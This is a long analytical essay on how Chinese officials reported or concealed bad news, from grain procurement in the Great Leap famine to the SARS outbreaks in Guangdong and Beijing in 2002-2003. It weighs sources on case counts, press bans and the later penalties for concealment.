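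Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain between 1954 and 1966 to find out who knew about the famine. The centre decided how much grain each province sent away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected went back to the villages. In 1959, provinces with worse famine were already returning more grain to their villages, so their officials evidently knew. The centre did not systematically reduce its demands on those provinces until 1961. In 1959 it exported 4.16 million tons of grain, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s.

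Some provincial officials fed peasants from state granaries without telling the central government. They seem to have felt a duty to the hungry but also to have been afraid to report the hunger, a combination that the simple formula cannot represent.

The comparison shows that the centre did not act, and Fan and colleagues infer that it did not know. They point out that it had reacted quickly to earlier disasters, such as the floods of 1954, when it cut the amount of grain it took from Hubei and sent the province 450,000 tons. But Zhou Xun (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from the Chinese archives that the failure of the Great Leap was soon evident and that people in power deliberately ignored it. Fan and colleagues themselves mention a few local reports of grain shortages in 1959. The centre told the officials concerned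 to find their own solutions, and some months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had become worse.

That same year the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao to criticize the campaign and the false harvest reports, and Mao purged him. The central leadership probably did not know how many people were dying, partly because it had shown everyone what happened to people who reported bad news.

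The best-known evidence that careers drove the excesses is weaker than its reputation suggests. It compares provinces run by full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked below them. The argument, as *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) explains it, is that full members had little hope of rising further because the Politburo had only about 20 seats and veterans of the revolution held most of them, while alternates could still hope to become full members. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) found that provinces run by alternates took about 3 per cent more excess grain from their farmers than provinces run by full members, which corresponded to about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people.

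If that were right, the leaders with the most to gain would have done the most harm. But the *American Political Science Review*, which published the article, warns in its *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make the core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared alternates and full members who ranked close to the dividing line, and found a gap three times as large as the average one. This gives the claim some support, though Kung also co-wrote the original article. Both studies measure how much grain leaders took, which is only indirect evidence about reporting. From 1958, the amount a province had to collect depended on its estimated harvest, so a leader who exaggerated the harvest committed himself to collecting more. There is no serious doubt that local officials misreported the harvests, but how much of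 this they did to win promotion is not settled.

### How the centre got around its own officials

The usual channels for getting information around the hierarchy failed during the famine. Local officials staged the inspection tours of visiting leaders, and the press reported record harvests. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal the shortage. The statistical service had no field offices. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the genuine figures in case the centre asked for them later.

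In Xinyang prefecture, Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. Mao heard about it on 24 October 1960, half a year later. He then sent senior colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to report what they saw in their home villages. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961 before he grasped the extent of the famine.

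By 2003 the centre had better channels of information, but it still had good reason to distrust routine reports. The head of the national statistics bureau said that inspectors had found 18,300 breaches of the statistics rules in 2002. A Party member told the Los Angeles Times that there was generally "a 90% gap" between official reports and reality. This is one man's impression, but he had drafted many such reports.

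For bad news, leaders relied most on internal reference reports (*neican*), restricted bulletins of information the Party considers too sensitive for the public. When a clinic in Hunan inoculated 9,000 villagers with expired medicine, the bulletins described the clinic's bloated staff and cost overruns, which the newspapers left out. According to Hu Xingdou, a social scientist in Beijing, problems that reach the bulletins are normally resolved very quickly, but the bulletins avoid some subjects, including high-level corruption and military affairs. The military exception would presumably have covered the army's hospitals in Beijing.

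Petitions were in principle the most independent channel, because they came from people with no career in the party-state to protect. But township leaders who lost marks over complaints had reason to stop petitions before they reached higher officials.

Inspection tours depended on surprise. Wen Jiabao, who became premier in March 2003, had reportedly visited 1,800 counties in his career and was known to turn his motorcade down side roads without warning to talk to farmers. But one man can visit only a few places in a year. Leaders also still sent personal emissaries, as Song dynasty emperors had done a thousand years before. These emissaries were unlikely to recognize a new virus, which is harder to spot than hunger or a closed factory.

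*Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016) describes a more systematic approach, in which the authority that needs reliable information goes directly to the raw data, bypassing the officials who would otherwise add up the figures at each level. The study finds that this has made the party-state better at gathering local intelligence, although it works poorly for some kinds of data. The approach probably works best for things the centre already knows it wants to count. In December 2002, nobody at the centre had a reason to ask Foshan or Heyuan for figures on a disease that did not yet have a name.

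## Guangdong, November 2002 to March 2003

Hospital doctors were the first people with something to report. On 10 December 2002 a 34-year-old chef who worked in Shenzhen, on the Hong Kong border, fell ill. He went home to Heyuan and entered the local hospital, which transferred him to Guangzhou two days later. By the end of the month six health workers in Heyuan and the physician who rode with him in the ambulance had caught his disease. Xu and colleagues traced this chain of infection afterwards, but six sick colleagues were hard to miss at the time. On 2 January 2003 a team of experts went to Heyuan and concluded that the patients had a viral infection.

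### Eighteen days from Heyuan to the ministry

A physician in Guangzhou who was treating a patient from Heyuan quickly told the local anti-epidemic station. The Institute of Medicine believes, based on what followed, that the station alerted the provincial health bureau, which then told the provincial government and the Ministry of Health. The ministry's first experts reached Guangzhou on 20 January, so somebody must have told the ministry before then. A new provincial government took office the same day and ordered an investigation at about the same time.

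Eighteen days is not slow for an unexplained pneumonia, since doctors had no test for the virus and, by Xu and colleagues' later count, only 22 people in the province had fallen ill by the end of December. Nothing in these weeks looks like an attempt to hide the outbreak from superiors.

There are two versions of what happened next in Zhongshan, a city south of Guangzhou. In the better-known one, experts from the ministry and the province investigated together, and their report reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January. It was marked "top secret", so only the province's most senior health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most staff had left for the Chinese New Year, which fell on 1 February. Both the Institute of Medicine and ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* rely for this version on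 John Pomfret of the Washington Post, who does not name his medical sources.

Feng's chronology in a Chinese science journal, *关于 SARS的发展与学术动态* (2003), gives earlier dates. Zhongshan reported its patients on 21 January, the province's experts finished a report that evening, and the health bureau sent a notice to the whole province on 23 January. In the notice, the bureau covered symptoms, treatment and disinfection, and asked localities to report cases promptly. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Gathering of information/intelligence about epidemic of infectious diseases in the Mainland*, a chapter of its inquiry into SARS, also dates the notice to 23 January and adds that the bureau attached the investigation report.

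There may have been two reports, or one report whose date and handling were later described incorrectly. The difference matters because, if Feng's dates are right, the hospitals had a warning nine days before the holiday. The date of 23 January is better supported because a legislative inquiry and a Chinese chronology agree on it, while the three-day delay depends on anonymous informants. The secrecy mark is also uncertain. An editor's memoir in Time describes an envelope marked *neibu* and translates this as "top secret", but the word means "internal" and usually indicates a weaker restriction.

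The accounts also disagree about what the experts wrote. According to the Institute of Medicine, the secret report did not mention that the disease seemed to be considerably contagious. Feng writes that the experts found it extremely infectious, Time describes advice to isolate patients and wear masks, goggles and gloves, and the Hong Kong inquiry found detailed information on infection control. If all four describe the same document, the Institute of Medicine is probably wrong.

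Either way, the warning did not reach enough wards. The Guangzhou City Government (2003) admitted at its press conference on 11 February that health workers had caught the disease in hospitals where staff were unaware of it and lacked protective equipment. According to Xu and colleagues, health workers were 32 per cent of the people who fell ill in January and 27 per cent in February.

On 3 February the province required all hospitals to report cases, so the provincial bureau no longer depended on individual doctors choosing to report them. On 9 February the province issued guidelines on admitting patients and controlling infection. By the time it spoke to the press, it had a standard case definition and a running count of cases.

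On this evidence, Guangdong reported upward fairly well, but the provincial government may not have told the Party centre, which controlled the careers of Guangdong's leaders, until 8 February. The ministry had told other provinces' health bureaus about the outbreak around 7 February. Also on 8 February, rumours of a deadly flu spread through Guangzhou by text message. Once millions of people had heard them, the outbreak was almost certain to be exposed, and provincial leaders had little to gain by keeping it from the centre.

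The coincidence doesn't prove that the rumours prompted the message. The epidemic peaked that week and the first mandatory case reports were coming in, which was reason enough to write to the capital. The Institute of Medicine assumes that the health minister had told the vice-premier responsible for health, but it cannot say when.

### Denials, a press conference and a ban

The public had much worse information. In the first days of January, residents of Heyuan rushed to buy antibiotics, and a Guangzhou newspaper's website covered the panic. *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights in China, lists the headlines. One from 9 January called the unknown virus in Heyuan a rumour, a week after the experts had diagnosed a viral infection there. The commission's earlier paper, *Information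 Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003), quotes official claims that there was no epidemic and that changes in the weather had weakened people's immune systems.

Little more appeared until 8 February, when text messages about the disease spread. One read, "There is a fatal flu in Guangzhou." *SARS and the Chinese Media* (Zeitlin) cites a Chinese newspaper's count of 40 million messages that day and 45 million two days later. On 10 February the local media carried a short notice that acknowledged the disease and recommended, among other things, disinfecting the air with vinegar fumes. Pharmacies ran out of antibiotics, and shops in some cities ran out of vinegar.

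The province and the city of Guangzhou each held a press conference on 11 February. Provincial health officials announced 305 cases and five deaths up to 9 February. They conceded that no drug worked against the disease and that they had contained it only tentatively, but said the peak was over. The city reported more than a hundred cases and two deaths, and acknowledged that the disease was infectious and that many of the patients were health workers. It told residents there was no need to panic, the risk of dying was low and the patients' condition was under control. According to the Institute of Medicine, the city declared the illness "comprehensively" under effective control.

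The officials acknowledged the outbreak that day. They published a number and the most alarming fact, that hospital staff had been infected, but drew a much more reassuring conclusion than either justified. Three days later, according to Liu in *CONTAINING SARS*, the provincial police rounded up people suspected of spreading rumours about the disease by mobile phone.

For about a week the province's newspapers could report on the disease, and some questioned how the government had handled it. On 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped this coverage. The central government then banned all negative news when the National People's Congress, the national legislature, opened on 5 March. From that date, provincial leaders were not solely to blame for Guangdong's silence, because it was also national policy.

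Zeitlin, a former news agency correspondent who had just taught journalism in Guangzhou, attributes the provincial bans to Zhang Dejiang, Guangdong's Party secretary. In his account, which relies on newspaper editors and the Washington Post's unnamed sources, Zhang was still blocking coverage when the text messages spread, but the governor, Huang Huahua, gave the Guangzhou Daily permission to print the figures. Hu Jintao, the Party's new general secretary, then reportedly ordered that Guangdong's media be free to report, but Zhang's propaganda bureau reimposed the ban less than two weeks later. On 6 March, another newspaper disputed that the virus was under control. In response, Zhang made the newspaper recall its reporter from Beijing and threatened to close the paper.

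The halt on 23 February is well established. Zhang's personal part in it and his disagreement with the governor are not as well documented, though nothing in the public record contradicts them.

### The same 305 cases for six weeks

China released its next official total on 26 March, reporting 792 cases and 31 deaths in Guangdong up to 28 February, according to the American infectious disease bulletin *Chinese pneumonia outbreak linked to SARS*, published by CIDRAP. The global count of SARS cases had excluded Guangdong until that day. Including the province brought the count to 1,323, about three-fifths of which were the 792 Guangdong cases.

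Xu and colleagues later counted Guangdong's cases by the month people fell ill. The table compares their count with the latest total available to the public on each date.

| Date | Latest published total | People who had fallen ill, by the later count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | None | 195 |
| 11 February | 305, up to 9 February | Fewer than about 690 by 9 February |
| 28 February | 305 | 913 |
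| 25 March | 305 | Between 913 and 1,232 |
| 26 March | 792, up to 28 February | 913 by 28 February |

The later count gives no separate total for 9 February. There were 195 cases from before February, and nine days at the peak rate of about 55 new cases a day would have added 495. The true total by 9 February must therefore have been below 690, though it was probably well above 305.

Even so, the 305 cases Guangdong published could easily have been an honest count. Xu and colleagues counted people from the day they fell ill, but a health bureau learns of a patient only after he has gone to hospital and had an X-ray, and often only after three days of antibiotics have failed. At 55 new cases a day, a five-day delay leaves out 275 people, and adding them to the 305 gives 580.

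The following six weeks are harder to excuse. By the end of February the published total, still 305, was a third of the later count, and it did not change for almost another month while more people fell ill. When the February figures came out, they were fairly complete: the new total of 792 was 87 per cent of the later count. The gap may come from cases that investigators found afterwards, or from different definitions, since WHO warned in *Emergencies preparedness, response* that the 792 might include suspected as well as probable cases.

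After 9 February, deaths in Guangdong rose faster than cases. The figures given at the press conferences stopped at that date, with five deaths among 305 cases (1.6 per cent). By the end of the month the official total was 31 deaths, 26 of them after 9 February, and the rate was 3.9 per cent. Huang Fei, a deputy director of the provincial SARS office, recalled in China Daily's *The lessons learned from SARS* that 28 people died in the province that February, which agrees well with the official total. Patients with SARS could take weeks to die, so the press conference figures made the disease look milder than it was.

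Even that death rate is suspiciously low. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) estimated in May that 14 to 15 per cent of patients worldwide died. Guangdong's patients were fairly young, with a median age of 35, and some may have had ordinary pneumonia. Officials could also have missed or hidden deaths, but the first two explanations could account for the low rate on their own.

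On 28 March WHO (2003) reported that its team in China had gained access to "meticulous records" on SARS cases. The February data therefore existed, but for a long time nobody published them. It is unclear who held them back. The province collected the case reports, but the ministry spoke for China to WHO, and no account gives the date on which the province sent the ministry its February total.

Guangdong officials may have made one outright false claim. According to Liu, on 14 March they refused to hand over specimens and claimed there had been no new cases. In the later count, 319 people in the province fell ill that month, about ten a day. Liu gives no source for the remark, and the officials may have meant a particular place or day.

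The gap also affected the public. The provincial health department did not begin announcements about personal protection and prompt treatment until 27 March, the day after the new figures came out and seven weeks after the peak.

### The unanswered fax from Hong Kong

Hong Kong's Department of Health learned of the outbreak from the newspapers on 10 February. One of its senior doctors telephoned officials in Guangdong, could not reach anyone and sent a fax asking about the number of patients, their symptoms and their treatment. She got no reply to the fax or to later calls. The ministry allowed Guangdong's health authorities to exchange information directly with Hong Kong on only four diseases: cholera, malaria, viral hepatitis and HIV/AIDS. An official who answered would have exceeded his authority, so the lack of a reply does not show that anyone feared for a promotion.

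Doctors were less constrained. Two microbiologists from the University of Hong Kong went to Guangzhou on 11 February, met the head of a respiratory research centre and collected samples from patients.

Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, where at least 12 guests and visitors caught the virus. They carried it to hospitals in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Kwong Wah, the Hong Kong hospital that admitted the doctor, came through the epidemic unscathed. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's inquiry attributes this partly to staff who had already heard about Guangdong and were on their guard. This is only one hospital, but it suggests that warning hospitals could help protect them. The inquiry also blamed Hong Kong's health department for missing more than ten local press reports in January.

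### What provincial leaders stood to lose

The best-documented motive is the desire to keep the public calm. In its statement of 11 February, the city urged residents not to panic and dismissed rumours of plague and a biological attack. The empty pharmacies show that the fear of panic was reasonable. The Party's central leadership had also made stability a priority.

Time's memoir gives a more specific motive for Zhang's early ban, that panic would cut into the huge sums people spend on food and travel at New Year, but it cites no source for this. In the one remark it quotes, which comes from an anonymous source, Zhang asks his deputy why newspapers should write about the matter if they won't cover it responsibly, and he doesn't mention money. The holiday also can't explain the second ban, because the festival was over by 23 February.

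A wider concern for investment and trade would explain both bans. The Institute of Medicine finds evidence that the provincial government weighed the effect of publicity on the local economy, but it cites press reports, including one of Pomfret's, and no minutes or directives. The concern is plausible in a province whose economy had grown quickly for a decade. However, even a frank, public-spirited government would have had to consider the economic effects, and the Institute concedes that officials anywhere would face a similar dilemma.

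The argument about the leaders' own standing is inferred from the timing. Zhang had run the province only since November, and the new provincial government was three weeks old when it faced the press, so their superiors had little besides the outbreak to judge them by. The national leadership was also changing. Fewsmith writes in *China's Response to SARS* that China's failure to report the disease promptly was apparently due to a desire for stability during the transition and a habit of bureaucratic secrecy.

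But newcomers also had an excuse, because the first patients fell ill before any of them took office. Zhang could have blamed his predecessor, Li Changchun, but that would have been unwise because Li had risen to the Politburo and ran propaganda for the whole country. Nobody has shown that Zhang reasoned this way, and the outbreak did not stop his rise.

Career concerns alone don't easily explain the reported quarrel over the newspapers. Huang and Zhang were both new and both had something to lose, yet Huang let the figures out and Zhang suppressed them. Zeitlin describes Huang as an ally of Hu, and Zhang as loyal to Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, who still headed the military. Perhaps each man did what he thought his own patron would approve of. But if Hu had ordered openness, Zhang's second ban defied the Party's general secretary, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect his career.

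Lan (2005), in *OPEN GOVERNMENT AND TRANSPARENT POLICY*, suggests that the province simply did not know what to do and waited for orders, out of an old habit of deferring to the central government. This explanation fits January quite well but 23 February badly, because the province had already announced the outbreak by then, and silencing the press again required it to act.

### The officials' defence

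At the press conference on 11 February, the head of Guangdong's health department said that "it was fine not to tell the public" because the law did not require him to. His claim had some legal basis. Under the infectious disease law of 1989, a province had to publicize an epidemic only once the ministry had authorized it to, and atypical pneumonia was not on the list of diseases that officials had to report. Secrecy rules also supported his position. Fewsmith interprets the 1989 law as already forbidding officials to conceal dangerous outbreaks, but that ban is hard to apply to a disease the law did not list.

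The city of Guangzhou had less excuse, because its own open-government rules, which took effect on 1 January 2003, made disclosure the norm and secrecy the exception. According to Lan, the rules were among the most progressive in China. However, they exempted matters of government security, and a cautious official could have classed an epidemic as one.

The officials could also say, with some truth, that they knew little about the disease. Zhong Nanshan, the province's leading respiratory specialist, told reporters on 11 February that doctors had not found the cause but that it might be a new variant of a virus. A week later the chief virologist of the national disease control centre, who had examined two samples, announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. Doctors also did not know how most patients had caught the disease. Of the people who fell ill in February, 58 per cent were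 not health workers and knew of no contact with another patient.

By then, however, doctors had known for more than a month that patients could infect hospital staff. Uncertainty about other aspects of the disease might excuse a failure to predict its spread, but it was a poor reason to announce that everything was under control. The claim that the peak had passed was correct, since new cases fell sharply in the first half of February, but at least 700 more people in the province fell ill between 9 February and the end of April. According to Jamestown Foundation's *SARS CRISIS*, several officials and Zhong later admitted that "under control" had been inaccurate because doctors knew so little about the virus.

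Foreign experts rated Guangdong's medical work more highly than its publicity. When a WHO team finally reached Guangzhou in early April, it praised the province's measures and, in Feng's account, urged doctors there to publish what they had learned from hundreds of recovered patients. Jamestown's sources in Beijing and Guangzhou say that Wu Yi, a senior national leader who soon became health minister, had travelled south in late March and scolded local officials for mishandling treatment and publicity. The sources do not mention any complaint that the province had withheld information from the central government.

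## Beijing in spring 2003 and the switch to punishing concealment

Beijing's first SARS patient entered an army hospital, No. 301, on 2 March 2003. According to the Institute of Medicine, the doctors in charge had little information about the disease, although Guangdong's hospitals had received a notice about it in January. The national disease control centre did not tell hospitals across the country how to stop the disease from spreading until 3 April, when SARS had been in Beijing's wards for a month.

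Beijing also differed from Guangdong in what it told its superiors. Guangdong kept its outbreak from the public for weeks, but it had a running count of cases by early February, and the Ministry of Health knew about the outbreak. Beijing's city government kept the size of its outbreak even from the Party centre. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who investigated both outbreaks, told Beijing Review (2013) that experts had the true total for Guangdong but not for Beijing, and that some officials thought the figure should stay secret.

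### From the hospital ward to the State Council

In principle, a Beijing hospital reported a case to its district's disease control centre, the district told the city's health bureau, the city told the Ministry of Health, and the ministry told the State Council, China's cabinet. Nearly every handover had problems.

Hospitals already had reasons to leave cases out of their reports. Chinese doctors complained that hospitals often falsified their statistics because funding could depend on indicators such as the death rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*. In Guangdong, Zeng found that many hospitals had covered up confirmed cases because staff were afraid of being held responsible for new infections. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about Guangdong's true total, unless the province found the missing cases later. He describes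 no such cover-up in Beijing's hospitals, but patients and staff were catching the virus there too, so staff probably had a similar fear.

The city's health bureau then had to collect figures from hospitals it did not run. Gao Qiang, the executive vice-minister of health, said at a press conference that 131 of the 175 larger hospitals belonged to the city and its districts and counties, 14 to the health and education ministries, 14 to various industries and 16 to the armed forces (CCTV, *Official explains rise of SARS cases in Beijing*, 2003). More than 70 hospitals had SARS patients, and they did not share information with each other.

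The worst gap in reporting was at the military hospitals. Mulvenon writes in *The Crucible of Tragedy*, a study of relations between the Party and the army, that the disease spread from No. 301 to two other army hospitals while nobody in the military gave the city the case numbers. Wolfgang Preiser, a member of WHO's team, said in PBS NewsHour's *SARS in Beijing Worse Than Chinese Officials Reported* (2003) that the military seemed to have its own reporting system, with no link to the city's. The ministry nevertheless insisted that its figures covered the army's hospitals.

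On 7 April Premier Wen Jiabao visited the national disease control centre and said that the army was not reporting cases to the city or the central government. The centre's director, Li Liming, reportedly replied that Beijing would never have had an epidemic if civilians had controlled the military hospitals from the start. Both remarks come from a journalist's interview with someone who was at the meeting. Li had an interest in blaming the army, because disease control was his job.

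Patients in army hospitals can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 44 hospitals outside the city's control had SARS patients, at least 26 of the city's own hospitals must have had some too. When the State Council's inspectors began their rounds in mid-April, the official count for all of Beijing was 37. If all 37 were in those 26 hospitals, they would average fewer than two patients each. Some of the patients may have been only suspected cases, but the city was almost certainly undercounting in the hospitals it ran.

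The next step, reporting from the city to the ministry, also failed. According to the Institute of Medicine, the city government apparently believed it could handle the outbreak alone and turned down the ministry's help. Fewsmith, relying on the Washington Post's reporting, writes that city officials covered up the situation much as the army did, and that the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, apparently knew but could not control it. If so, Zhang also failed to pass on what he knew.

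Gao denied any cover-up. He blamed the difficulty of diagnosing a new disease, the lack of communication between hospitals, and his own ministry, which had given local health authorities no clear instructions on what to report. Cao Liping (2003), who worked at the ministry's supervision centre, similarly blamed fragmented management and blocked channels of information. These explanations are partly true. But in April, Gao's team of several hundred people went from hospital to hospital registering patients and had a usable count within four days, and the explanations don't show why nobody did this earlier. The city could have started on its 131 hospitals in March without permission from the army or anyone else.

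The government never made it easy to divide the blame between the city and the army. WHO's *Update on China* (2003) noted that the government's new figures did not show how many patients were in military hospitals.

### The official count and what the centre did with it

On 2 April Wen chaired a State Council meeting on SARS. Based on a briefing from the Ministry of Health, the meeting declared that SARS had "already been brought under ...". It put Zhang Wenkang in charge of a small group to lead prevention and report promptly to WHO. The next day, Zhang told a news conference that Beijing had 12 cases.

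| Date | Beijing cases | Deaths | Announced or defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 | 3 | Zhang Wenkang, health minister |
| 9 April | 22 | 4 | Ma Xiaowei, vice-minister of health |
| 17 April | 37 | 4 | Foreign Ministry |
| 20 April | 339 | 18 | Gao Qiang, executive vice-minister of health |

The first figure, three deaths among 12 patients, should have worried anyone who looked at it closely, because it meant a death rate of 25 per cent. At the rate Beijing eventually recorded, about 7.5 per cent, three deaths would imply about 40 patients, and more if some of those still in hospital were going to die. Three deaths are too few for a good estimate, and nobody knew the true rate in early April. But Guangdong had reported only about 4 per cent for February, so either the disease had become much deadlier by the time it reached Beijing or most of Beijing's cases were missing from the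 count.

The State Council believed the briefing, so it left the outbreak to a ministry that could not give orders to the city or the army. Daily SARS reports became mandatory for every province only in mid-April. Liu Qi, Beijing's Party secretary, reportedly told Zeng later that the city would have had 100 fewer patients if he had heard Zeng's advice ten days earlier. That estimate is probably too low, because Beijing's hospitals were admitting more than 100 patients a day at the peak.

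If the account of Wen's visit is right, the premier knew by 7 April that the army was withholding cases, so the city's deception no longer explains the centre's false figures after that date. Two days later Ma announced the figure of 22 and assured reporters, "Today, the numbers I report are correct." The same day, a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, said publicly that three military hospitals alone had at least 120 patients. On 17 April the Foreign Ministry was still defending the count of 37. According to Voice of America's *China Defends Reporting of SARS Cases* (2003), its spokesman argued that the figures must be right because the Health Ministry had worked very hard on them. For at least ten days, then, the national government kept publishing figures that its premier had reason to doubt.

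The jump from 37 to 339 also overstates how many cases officials had been hiding. On 18 April Zhang agreed to change the definition of a SARS patient. James Maguire, who headed a WHO team, expected the change to raise Beijing's count significantly, and said in Voice of America's *Chinese Leaders Order Better Reporting of SARS Cases* (2003) that he would not be surprised by a figure of 200 or more. Doctors had also confirmed some earlier suspected cases, and another 402 people were still suspected of having SARS on 20 April. Nobody has worked out how much of the increase came from the new definition and how much from patients the hospitals or the city had left out.

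### What Beijing's leaders stood to lose in March

The usual explanation for the city's silence is the National People's Congress, which met in Beijing from 5 to 18 March and installed the new president and premier. The Institute of Medicine writes that the city authorities hid the extent of the outbreak for fear of disturbing the meeting. Its evidence is Jiang Yanyong's account that medical staff at Beijing's military hospitals were briefed on the dangers of SARS in early March and told not to publicize what they had learned in case it interfered with the congress. The city's leaders may well have had the same concern, but no comparable testimony about them has come out.

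Liu had led Beijing's Party committee only since the previous October, and the mayor, Meng Xuenong, had been in office since January. Everyone who would decide on their next posts was in the city for those two weeks. A visible outbreak in the host city would have been an embarrassing start for both.

The congress explains why the city kept the news from the public and from ordinary doctors. But a confidential report to the Party centre would not have alarmed the delegates, so the congress explains silence toward the centre only if city leaders feared how the centre would react, for instance by blaming them or taking over. Habits of secrecy may also have contributed, since Fewsmith finds them even within the political system.

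The dates also make it unlikely that city leaders hid a large outbreak from the congress, because most of the patients fell ill after it ended. The Institute of Medicine describes the epidemic as "raging" in Beijing by 1 March, but this cannot be right, because the city's first known patient had not yet entered hospital. Investigators later traced at least 59 Beijing cases to a man who flew in from Hong Kong on 15 March, three days before the congress closed.

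The city withheld the worst news in late March and the first half of April, after the delegates had gone home. Perhaps officials who had kept quiet about a few cases could no longer report many without admitting their earlier silence. They may also have hoped that the outbreak would end by itself, as Guangdong's seemed to be doing. The published count rose slowly, from 12 to 22 to 37, which fits both explanations but also fits simple disorganization.

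### The order of 17 April

The centre began checking the city's figures before it changed the rules. Gao's team began touring the hospitals on 15 April. Two days later Hu Jintao, the general secretary, called a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the top leadership body. The committee warned officials against covering up or delaying reports of SARS, and state television announced that there must be "no delay and no deceit in reporting". On 18 April Wen added that anyone who covered up cases or delayed the release of information would face harsh punishment, according to CCTV's *Chinese premier urges honesty over SARS* (2003).

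The Ministry of Health then told every province to report each day's cases by noon on the following day. This may have mattered as much as the threats, because until then a province could leave SARS out of its reports without writing anything false. Now an official who wanted to hide patients had to falsify a daily count. The State Council also sent inspection teams to 26 provinces to search government records for unreported cases, which made false counts much more likely to be discovered.

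On 18 April the official news agency, Xinhua, named Liu Qi as the head of a new task force on SARS, with Zhang Wenkang, Meng Xuenong and an army officer as his deputies. Two days later Zhang and Meng missed a press conference where they were due to speak, and within an hour of it Xinhua announced in one-line reports that the Party had removed them from their Party posts. The reports gave no reason, so officials elsewhere had to work out what the offence had been. A government source told Inter Press Service that the dismissals were a warning to provincial leaders to act promptly and cooperate. Factional balance may have played a part in the choice of these two men.

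The Institute of Medicine credits the Party with the change. The State Council's meeting on 2 April produced no serious response from lower levels, whereas the whole system mobilized after the Standing Committee met. But the messages officials received from the two meetings were also very different. The message from the first was that SARS was under control, and officials who believed this had no reason to act. It's therefore difficult to say how much of the response was due to the Party's authority and how much to the threat of punishment.

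### Punishing outbreaks and punishing their concealment

In April and May 2003, China's leadership raised the penalty for hiding an outbreak, which encourages reporting, but also the penalty for having one, which discourages it.

| Measure | Effect on an official with cases to report |
|---|---|
| Threat to punish cover-ups and delays | Makes concealment costlier |
| Daily count due by noon | Turns omission into falsification |
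| Inspection teams in 26 provinces | Make exposure more likely |
| Leaders accountable for the SARS situation in their area | Makes reporting costlier |
| Responsibility pledges | Make reporting costlier |
| Discipline for a "slack" response | Depends on what inspectors counted as slack |

The clearest case of punishing officials for the outbreak itself was the responsibility pledge, a written undertaking that made an official personally answerable for SARS cases in his area. The Chinese term, *junling zhuang*, originally referred to a commander's offer to accept punishment under military law if he failed. According to the Institute of Medicine, superiors imposed the pledges without much regard for local conditions such as the quality of clinics. A county head could do everything right and still have cases if migrant workers were coming home from Beijing in large numbers. The Institute concludes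 that the pledges made deception more likely, and that an official worried about his post might well choose to lie.

In May, with inspectors in most provinces, the risk of exposure was probably high enough to outweigh this. But inspections eventually end, and the Institute doubts that China could keep up such a mobilization for long. A pledge that stayed in force after the inspectors left would have given officials a stronger reason to hide a new outbreak than they had in 2002, when pneumonia cases did not count against them.

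The published reports of the order also don't mention an amnesty. A county head who had been hiding patients since March now faced heavier penalties if inspectors found them, but reporting them would have meant confessing to conduct the Standing Committee had just condemned. A promise not to punish anyone who corrected old figures by a certain date might have led officials to report more cases, but there is no sign that anyone proposed one.

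### How many officials the Party punished, and for what

By 8 May the authorities had dismissed or penalized more than 120 officials. Fewsmith lists 63 in Inner Mongolia, 12 in Anhui, 11 in Shandong and seven in the city of Changsha. Official media called this unprecedented, although Xinhua noted that Hunan alone had disciplined more than 60 cadres during the floods of 1998. A Singapore newspaper put the total at nearly 1,000 by the end of May. By the Ministry of Supervision's final count, reported in China Daily's *3,798 punished over SARS negligence* (2004), it had punished 3,798 civil servants and other staff for poor performance against SARS during 2003, or a little more than one for every county in the country.

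It is unclear how many of the punished officials had hidden anything. Human Rights Watch (2003) describes the first hundred or so as health officials who had lost their jobs for underreporting infections. Chinese official media referred more vaguely to a "slack" response, and the offences they listed included leaving one's post without permission as well as delaying or failing to report. The Ministry of Supervision did not break down its total of 3,798 by offence. If most of these officials had been punished for being absent or ineffective, the campaign mainly taught officials to appear active.

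What happened to Li Liming, the director who had complained to Wen about the military hospitals, shows that the two kinds of punishment continued side by side. In the spring of 2004, researchers at an institute under his centre caught the virus and started a small outbreak. China Daily (2004) reported in July that the Ministry of Health had replaced him. Few people would object to holding someone responsible for a laboratory leak, and a government that never punished negligence would have more leaks. But the next director to find a sick researcher on his staff might hesitate to report it, knowing that Li had been replaced.

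### Obedient numbers and excessive quarantine

The Institute of Medicine reports that manipulation of SARS case statistics remained a serious problem after 17 April. It says that when senior leaders demanded fewer cases, the statistics would then reflect their orders, but it cites only a newspaper report for this and gives no figures.

The pattern is hard to verify because the epidemic really was receding in May. Hospitals had isolated their patients, and the city had quarantined thousands of their contacts, so leaders who demanded fewer cases would have got them even from honest officials. Officials also could not have hidden large numbers of cases for long, because untreated and unisolated patients would have infected others and the outbreak would have flared up again, but it had ended by July. They could still have lowered the daily figures by leaving patients in the "suspected" category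 for a few more days, which would have left little trace.

The army remained evasive. In late April its logistics chief, Liao Xilong, ordered all military medical units to follow the Health Ministry's rules on SARS data. According to Mulvenon, soldiers made up an estimated 8 per cent of China's cases, but on 14 May Liao declared that the army had none. Around the same time Keiji Fukuda of WHO complained that the military was not sharing key details with the civilian authorities. New regulations that month put military departments under a joint national command during health emergencies, which Fewsmith thought would be a breakthrough if it worked. The threats of April had mostly targeted civilian cadres, and the army's behaviour changed less than theirs.

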